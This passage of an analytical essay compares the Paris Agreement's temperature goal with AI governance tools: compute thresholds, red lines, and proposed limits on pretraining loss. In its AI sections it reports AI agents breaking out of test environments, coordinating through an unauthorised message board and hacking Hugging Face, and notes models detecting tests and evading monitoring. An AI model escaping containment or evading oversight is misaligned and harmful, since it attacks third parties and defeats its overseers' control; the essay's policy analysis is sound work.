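| RCP8.5 with current policies | 4.5°C | 2.8°C | 1.7°C |
| Draft decision in Antalya | More than 4°C | 2.6°C | More than 1.4°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | 0.9°C |
| Hausfather and colleagues, average baseline with current policies | 3.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.7°C |
| UNEP, forecasts at the time of Paris with current policies | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.2–0.7°C |

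Each side of the political argument has interpreted the lower forecasts to suit its own position. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that the old projections were simply wrong and that the UN has presented a correction as a success. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) takes the retirement of RCP8.5 as a sign that the Paris Agreement is getting results. The think tank is right about the part of the fall that depends on RCP8.5, but its argument does not account for the remaining 0.7°C, which starts from an average baseline rather than an extreme one. The Commission gives Paris too much credit, since Hausfather and colleagues expect that cheaper clean energy would have lowered the forecasts even without the agreement.

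Even the 0.7°C is a rough estimate. Nobody knows where in the range of baselines the world would have ended up, and the average may be slightly low because some scenarios already assumed cheaper clean energy. If CO2 accounted for the whole 0.7°C, emissions over the century would be about 1,600 billion tonnes lower, more than fifty times what the slowdown since 2015 has avoided so far. Almost all of the improvement therefore consists of future emissions that modellers no longer expect, and governments could still cause some of them. In a scenario where governments undo the past decade's policies and clean energy spreads more slowly, the forecast returns to about 3.3°C.

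Small year-to-year changes in warming forecasts deserve little attention. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its forecast for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but 0.1°C of that drop came from new methods. It forecast 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries fully deliver their pledges. A year later, UNEP's figure for the pledges was 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's latest forecast rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data.

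### A test against a forecast from before Paris

One way around the choice of baseline is to project past trends statistically and see whether the world departed from them. The statistician Adrian Raftery and his colleagues had made such a projection from data up to 2015. Raftery, in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, describes what they found when they added the years to 2024. They split each country's emissions into three factors:

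CO2 emissions = population × economic output per person × CO2 per unit of output

Governments have few acceptable ways to reduce the first two, so climate policy works mostly through the last, carbon intensity. Worldwide, it fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1960 and 2015 and by about 3 per cent a year after the Paris Agreement, not far short of the 4 per cent that the national pledges implied.

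Emissions still rose by almost 1 per cent a year because the world economy grew by about 4 per cent (1.04 × 0.97 ≈ 1.01). *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (University of Washington, 2025) draws the same conclusion. Raftery describes the 4 per cent as growth per person, up from 2 per cent before 2015, but the calculation works only if it is growth in total output. If output per person had grown by 4 per cent, population growth would have pushed emissions up faster than they actually rose. Economic growth may therefore have sped up less than he suggests.

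| | Projection from data to 2015 | Projection from data to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 | 2.8°C | 2.4°C |
| Very likely range | 2.1–3.9°C | 1.7–3.2°C |
| Chance of staying below 2°C | 5% | 17% |
| Chance of exceeding 3°C | 26% | 9% |

If every country kept its pledge and then continued improving at the same rate until 2100, projected warming would be 2.1°C. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, an explainer on the same study, puts the fall in projected warming since Paris at 0.2°C rather than 0.4°C. The team revised both its methods and its data, which may explain the difference.

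Raftery says the data are consistent with Paris having caused the improvement, but does not claim to know that it did. Cheap solar panels could also have caused it. Because the study compares nine years with the average of the previous 55, it cannot show whether carbon intensity had begun to fall faster shortly before the conference. But its forecast is based on data from before the treaty existed, so nobody could have chosen it to make the treaty look good.

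### Share prices and the cost of capital

Investors react to news much faster than emissions change, so a change in prices soon after December 2015 is easier to link to Paris than a change in emissions over ten years. If investors expect governments to act on the goal, they may see coal mines and steelworks as riskier and demand a higher return for owning them. Raising money would then become more expensive for polluting companies, and some of their projects would no longer be worthwhile.

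Several studies have found such a change. *Propensity score with factor loadings* (Forino, Mercatanti and Morelli, 2025) summarises research by Bolton and Kacperczyk, some of it with co-authors, which found that investors demand extra return from companies exposed to the shift away from carbon. This premium became large and statistically significant only after the Paris Agreement. Monasterolo and De Angelis found that markets regarded low-carbon share indices as less risky after the agreement.

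Forino and colleagues ran their own test on the S&P Europe 350, an index of large companies from 16 countries, to see how the agreement affected companies that had shown a commitment to the environment by issuing green bonds. These bonds raise money exclusively for environmental projects. Companies that issue them differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers used share prices from before the agreement to identify a few common patterns and measure how closely each company followed them, then used these measurements to estimate how likely each company was to issue green bonds. They weighted the companies so that issuers and non-issuers had similar share-price histories, and compared the two groups' returns just after the agreement.

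The green-bond issuers did significantly worse. Forino and colleagues take this as a sign that investors had become willing to accept lower returns from green companies. But such a shift should have raised these companies' returns at first. Investors who want a 10 per cent return will pay €100 for a share that pays €10 a year indefinitely, and if they come to accept 8 per cent, they will pay €125. The share's owner gains 25 per cent immediately and earns less only afterwards. The weaker performance could also mean that investors expected the treaty to cost these companies money, or that something unrelated hurt them in the same quarter.

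The studies of the carbon premium are more persuasive because their results match theory and because the premium appeared after Paris. But investors might have been responding to the national pledges, the breadth of support for the treaty or falling prices for renewable energy. Share prices do not show which of these mattered to investors, let alone whether they cared about the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C.

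Changes in prices also don't show how much money moved. Annual green bond issuance grew fivefold between 2016 and 2019, to more than $250 billion. Forino and colleagues cite an estimate that the Paris goals required about $93 trillion over 15 years, or about $6 trillion a year. The bonds issued in 2019 would cover about 4 per cent of one year's needs, and some would have paid for projects that companies were going to build anyway.

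*Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) found that after the Paris Agreement, managers discussed environmental issues more prominently in the conference calls where companies present their results to investors. It was unclear whether companies also did more about these issues. Those that pledged to cut their emissions tended to reduce them afterwards, but they may already have been planning to do so.

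### What experts think would have happened

For *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed experts on climate policy. They said how far they agreed with a set of statements, first for the real world and then for an imagined one in which governments had never concluded a Paris Agreement. The OECD collected 70 responses from government officials in 64 countries, who mostly judged their own countries, and 178 from researchers, business people and others in 46 countries, who judged the world.

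| Statement | Average agreement, 2015 | 2040, with Paris | 2040, without Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions is a national priority (officials) | 66% | Nearly 90% | 50–60% |
| Cutting emissions is an international priority (others) | 63% | Over 80% | Below 60% |
| National policies are stringent (officials) | 45% | Over 80% | About 50% or less |
| International policies are stringent (others) | 35% | Over 70% | About 50% or less |

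The experts thought progress began before Paris. When they looked back to 2000, their agreement that climate change was an international priority was only about 35 per cent, and it had risen a great deal by the time of the conference. In their view, the treaty's main contribution in its first decade was keeping attention from fading when other crises competed for it. That would be valuable for a problem with no single shock to keep it on the agenda. But the pledges due every five years could have held governments' attention just as well as the temperature goal, and the survey does not separate the two.

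There are good reasons to discount the size of these differences. Many of the respondents design or study climate policy for a living and have reason to believe that the treaty matters. They also had to imagine a world with no such agreement in 2015 or later. If governments had failed in Paris, they would probably have tried again, as they did after Copenhagen, and a later treaty might have provided some of the same benefits. The figures for 2040, both with and without the agreement, are forecasts that nobody can check yet.

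The survey is better evidence of whether experts believe the pledges. Officials' agreement that their own country's progress matched its pledge averaged about 60 per cent. The other experts were much more doubtful about the world as a whole. Their agreement that policies were on track and consistent with one another was between 25 and 37 per cent. Officials may know more about their own policies, but they have an interest in defending them. If most governments think they are keeping their promises while outsiders doubt it, the pledges do little to assure countries that others will act.

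### Net-zero promises and stalled policies

The temperature goal's influence on net-zero laws is easier to trace than any of these effects. Britain and the EU legislated net zero by 2050 after the IPCC published the report on 1.5°C that governments had requested in Paris. A treaty that named only 2°C would have implied a later date, and one with no number would have given modellers no temperature limit from which to calculate a date. Some governments might have adopted net zero anyway, since research on cumulative emissions already implied that CO2 emissions must eventually stop.

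Long-term promises like these lower the forecasts considerably. Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Adding the long-term targets that governments have formally submitted or made binding lowers this to 2.1°C, and adding every other announced goal lowers it to 1.9°C. This reduction of 0.5°C to 0.7°C is about as large as the whole improvement that Hausfather and colleagues attribute to policy and technology since the earlier baselines, but it depends on governments keeping promises that mostly fall due after today's leaders have left office. By mid-November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the draft decision in Antalya, but only 81 had submitted long-term strategies.

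Present policies have not kept up with the Paris goal. Climate Action Tracker finds that governments' collective progress has stalled for five years, as retreats in some countries have cancelled out advances in others. It describes the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back their policies "at a staggering level". It calculates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to projected warming. Raftery puts the effect of the American withdrawal at 0.1°C, but warns that it could be larger if the United States uses more fossil fuels. Companies' commitments have also become looser. The Science Based Targets initiative has made net-zero targets optional in its new standard.

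Meanwhile, clean sources met all of the increase in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and Climate Action Tracker thinks global emissions could soon peak. If they peak while major governments are weakening their climate policies, the falling cost of clean energy will be a more likely explanation than the Paris goal.

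## Compute thresholds and red lines in AI governance

AI governance has no headline number comparable to 1.5°C. Governments, companies and researchers have drawn several kinds of line, each based on a different measurement.

| Kind of line | What people measure | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act | Extra safety duties |
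| Tested capability | What a model can do | In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards |
| Probability of harm | The estimated chance of an accident | In American nuclear rules, less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year | The operator must show that it meets the figure |
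| Forbidden use or behaviour (red line) | Whether somebody uses AI in a certain way, or a system does a certain thing | The EU's ban on social scoring | Prohibition |

The probability example comes from nuclear power because AI regulators have not adopted a comparable figure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish capability thresholds, which a company may cross if it has adequate safeguards, from red lines, which apply regardless of safeguards. They add that people do not use either term consistently.

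### What crossing a compute threshold triggers

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

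10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model would be above the European line and below the American ones.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower line | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, upper line | 10²⁴ | Training is forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk" and imposes safety duties |
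| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | The developer reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

The EU presumes that a model is dangerous if its training compute exceeds a threshold, but the developer can argue that it is not. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

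President Biden's order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, how they protected the trained models, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The two state laws kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty's limits. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. People could keep using existing models, including some just above the upper threshold, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP),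 but nobody could train a new model at that scale.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They do not claim that their upper limit of 10²⁴ is a natural threshold, and they chose a low figure because setting it too high could do enormous harm. Their limit is a hundredth of the American figure, partly because they want to stop training, while the American rules are meant only to collect information about it.

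### How better methods erode the line

A compute threshold works as a safety measure only if compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave evidence that it has become a poor one. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them with much less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) points out in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

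According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic told him in March 2025 that its Sonnet 3.7 model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP but that future models would be much bigger.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The effect on a fixed line is easy to calculate. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given capability, a line that starts at 10²⁶ must fall to

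10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

after t years to keep covering the same models. That is 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which at this rate would make up for about two years of progress. The rate is only an illustration, but Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that improvements during 2026 alone were worth a factor of about three.

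A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because a FLOP yields more capability every year. Carbon budgets do not have this problem, since the warming from a tonne of CO2 stays about the same.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone.

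Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He was responding to a proposal for limits based on pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments and for producing training data. A regulator could therefore learn something from a company's total computing power, even if the size of one run revealed little.

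The disclosure is limited evidence. McCandlish said "most" models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶. If so, the American threshold still covers those two. Nesov's estimates are guesses from outside the company, and AI developers usually keep these figures secret. Anthropic also has a stake in the rules, although McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

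The consequences are more serious for a treaty that bans training than for a law that requires reports. backslashN worries that computer clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues anticipated some of this, and their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which inspectors would enforce through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, so the treaty becomes harder to verify as it relies more on the research restrictions.

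### Where experts split

Experts disagreed about compute before these figures came out. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 379 specialists for their views on thresholds, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (average 1.56), that it should remain useful as technology changes (1.47) and that authorities should be able to enforce it (1.46). They also agreed that conflicts of interest could influence the choice of threshold (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), but objected less to governments doing so alone (−0.42).

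Compute meets the first of these criteria well but the second badly. This may explain why, of all 98 statements, the one that some thresholds should be defined by training compute had the widest spread of answers. Respondents from companies tended to disagree with using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but they may also know more about how quickly the measure goes out of date. Only about a fifth of the respondents who stated their sector were from companies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

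Respondents were also divided over whether a company should pause development when a model crosses a capability threshold, and whether models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds.

On average, the specialists surveyed opposed having a single compute threshold (−0.53) or a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They preferred different thresholds for different harms, which would make a weaker focal point than a single threshold. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. These answers suggest that specialists see a threshold mainly as a technical tool for sorting models.

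A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants, of whom 25 called compute an imperfect guide to risk and 26 wanted to combine it with other measures. One warned that a threshold set too high would be "decorative". Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask survey respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they were.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

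Red lines specify what AI must not do, so setting them doesn't require deciding how much compute is too much. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them.

| Subject | What the scientists wanted to rule out | What somebody would have to define |
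|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and help | How closely a person must check before approving |
| Power seeking | AI that unduly increases its own power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | AI that substantially helps people to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial, and compared with what |
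| Cyberattacks | AI that can carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | How much damage is serious |
| Deception | AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | How often is "consistently" |

The scientists recognised that their red lines needed precise tests, and wanted the tests ready before any AI came close to crossing a line. They put the burden of proof on developers. Countries would register large training runs, and companies would need to meet global standards to sell their products abroad.

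The statement was not binding, and the Hugging Face hack shows why its missing definitions matter. AI agents carried out a cyberattack without anyone telling them to, which looks like a breach of the fourth red line. Whether it was one depends on how much damage counts as serious, and no institution is responsible for deciding that.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) organised it with two partner organisations. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it.

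The organisers deliberately left the choice of lines to later negotiations. They also left out "extinction", because they expected the word to put off most of the political leaders and organisations they wanted. These decisions broadened the coalition but made its demand less definite. Governments had made the same trade-off over 2°C in Copenhagen.

### Whether a red line needs a sharp edge

Critics in online discussions of the Call objected that AI improves gradually and that they saw no point at which people would naturally stop. One argued that a vague agreement would only postpone the conflict until governments had to interpret it. Self-improvement illustrates the problem, since AI already writes code and helps run experiments at the companies that build it. If a red line forbids only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without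 reading it, and progress might hardly slow down.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, agreed that there was a grey area but thought people should respond by creating a threshold together. He wrote that nuclear and aviation regulators accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. They could have added or removed a zero, he argued, because having a threshold matters more than its exact value. Jaeger and Jaeger defended the 2°C target in the same way.

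Nuclear regulators did in fact choose different numbers of zeros. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, while the French limit is evidently 1 in 100,000. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the American limit could expect

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 accidents a year

or one a century. At the French limit it would be one every thousand years. Britain gives less weight to such numbers and asks operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably possible. All three countries run reactors under these systems, so Segerie is right that a line can work without being uniquely correct.

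AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that weaken the comparison. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. For AI, as one participant in the 2024 consultation complained, nobody knows or can agree on how to determine the probability. A developer told to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 could report almost any figure it liked. Nuclear operators also need a licence, which the regulator can withdraw, and inspectors visit their plants. But Behrens and Özcan find that AI companies mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined warning signs and responses.

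To solve the first problem, Segerie proposes keeping the treaty's wording general and having a technical body turn it into tests, which it would update as the science changed. A similar arrangement works for temperature limits and carbon budgets because everyone broadly accepts how to measure temperature. An AI body would have to choose what to measure as well as where to set the thresholds, and each company would have an interest in the result.

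The organisers of the Call also pointed to arms control as proof that rivals can agree. But one of their examples, the Biological Weapons Convention, better supports the critics, because it had no means of verifying compliance and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing.

### What governments have done

Behrens and Özcan observe that governments have often introduced risk thresholds only after an accident. The United States passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. The Hugging Face hack seems to have drawn attention to risk in a similar way, on a smaller scale, since AI became prominent in diplomacy soon afterwards. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

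On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for human control of the most advanced AI. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluation and a study of international oversight (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). The United States, China, Britain, India and Japan had not signed.

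Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents.

France hosted another meeting on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the resulting declaration. They promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), but set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

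On 25 November, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a dispute over the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, not over what AI should be forbidden to do.

The Global Call asked governments to conclude an agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not done so. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them to create a global safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His deadline is almost eleven months later than the Call's.

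## Proposed shared limits on AI capability

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to train better models with less computing power. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies limit how well a model predicts text, which is a closer measure of what the model can do than computing power is. Developers can improve prediction with more computing power or better methods, so a limit on it would cover both.

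### How pretraining loss works

Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for results, such as solving a science problem or writing code that works. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the start of the sentence, looks up the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A word that the model was certain of scores zero, and an unexpected word scores high. The average over all the words is the loss. Here is the sum for two models, with invented probabilities:

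| Next word | Model A's probability | Score | Model B's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.00 | | 1.47 |

This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 7.4 for model A and 4.4 for model B. Model A's average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely words. Real models predict tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words.

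### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that later techniques mostly harness it. OpenAI published its own scores with the essay, although this showed competitors more clearly where it stood. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table below shows the main points on the scale, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token.

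| Loss | What Pachocki links to it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet reached | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to train models below a stated loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A new limit and milestone would then follow. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at detecting when they are being tested. Companies now look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Pachocki's example of a milestone is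 a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date for it to take effect.

The scale describes the past better than it predicts what comes next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what new capabilities will appear in the next window, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them.

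Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A developer with a model at a loss of 0.76 would have needed almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but would need less than five months at the new one.

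Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took its measurements. OpenAI's test uses code, which developers have recently emphasized more in training, so newer models might score well without being better at predicting text in general. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary that collects many of these reactions, doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out.

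There is some evidence against Ord's suspicion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested downloadable models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and got much the same results from each. But other companies made those models, so the test can't settle whether OpenAI's curve is exaggerated.

### The essay by Altman and Brockman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Pachocki at once. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

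Altman and Brockman wrote in an essay that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that every leading company should be willing to make this commitment. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

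That judgment is harsh but hard to refute at present, because nobody can break a limit that has no set value. OpenAI has at least shown that it can stop. According to Constantin, the company says it halted work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent broke out of a test environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The essay cites this in arguing for shared rules, since a company that pauses alone falls behind.

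### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan answered with Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

It ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that his examples compare loss with AECI, an index of overall capability where higher scores are better.

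| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of OpenAI's four models but is only the third most capable. Mowshowitz found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from reasoning models and other work after pretraining.

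Kaplan also warned that developers can shift the score by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for results may learn to get them in ways nobody intended.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall:

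6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

So a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent for the remaining speed. The remaining speed might be higher, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else. Ivanov doubts whether his result applies to the leading companies in that situation. He adds that halving the speed would be better than nothing and might even be about right.

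The companies' scores are not comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall. Testing every model on the same text would not be enough, because Anthropic's models break text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. A model that divides the passage into 8 tokens has a loss of 1.5 per token, while one that divides it into 12 has a loss of 1.0. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would be easy.

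Kaplan offered to share data with OpenAI. He wants companies to use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR is more favourable to loss as a measure. She called it a natural quantity to track and to "create limits around" in many schemes. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He was less worried than Kaplan about comparability because he thought the progress of each company's own models matters most at first.

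### Calls to pace development

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face hack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research.

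Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps in his plan, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

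On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control as the company's monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. None of these limits how capable a model may be. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity would serve that purpose. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start".

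Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. He outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, though he still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic also promised to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and from then on to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

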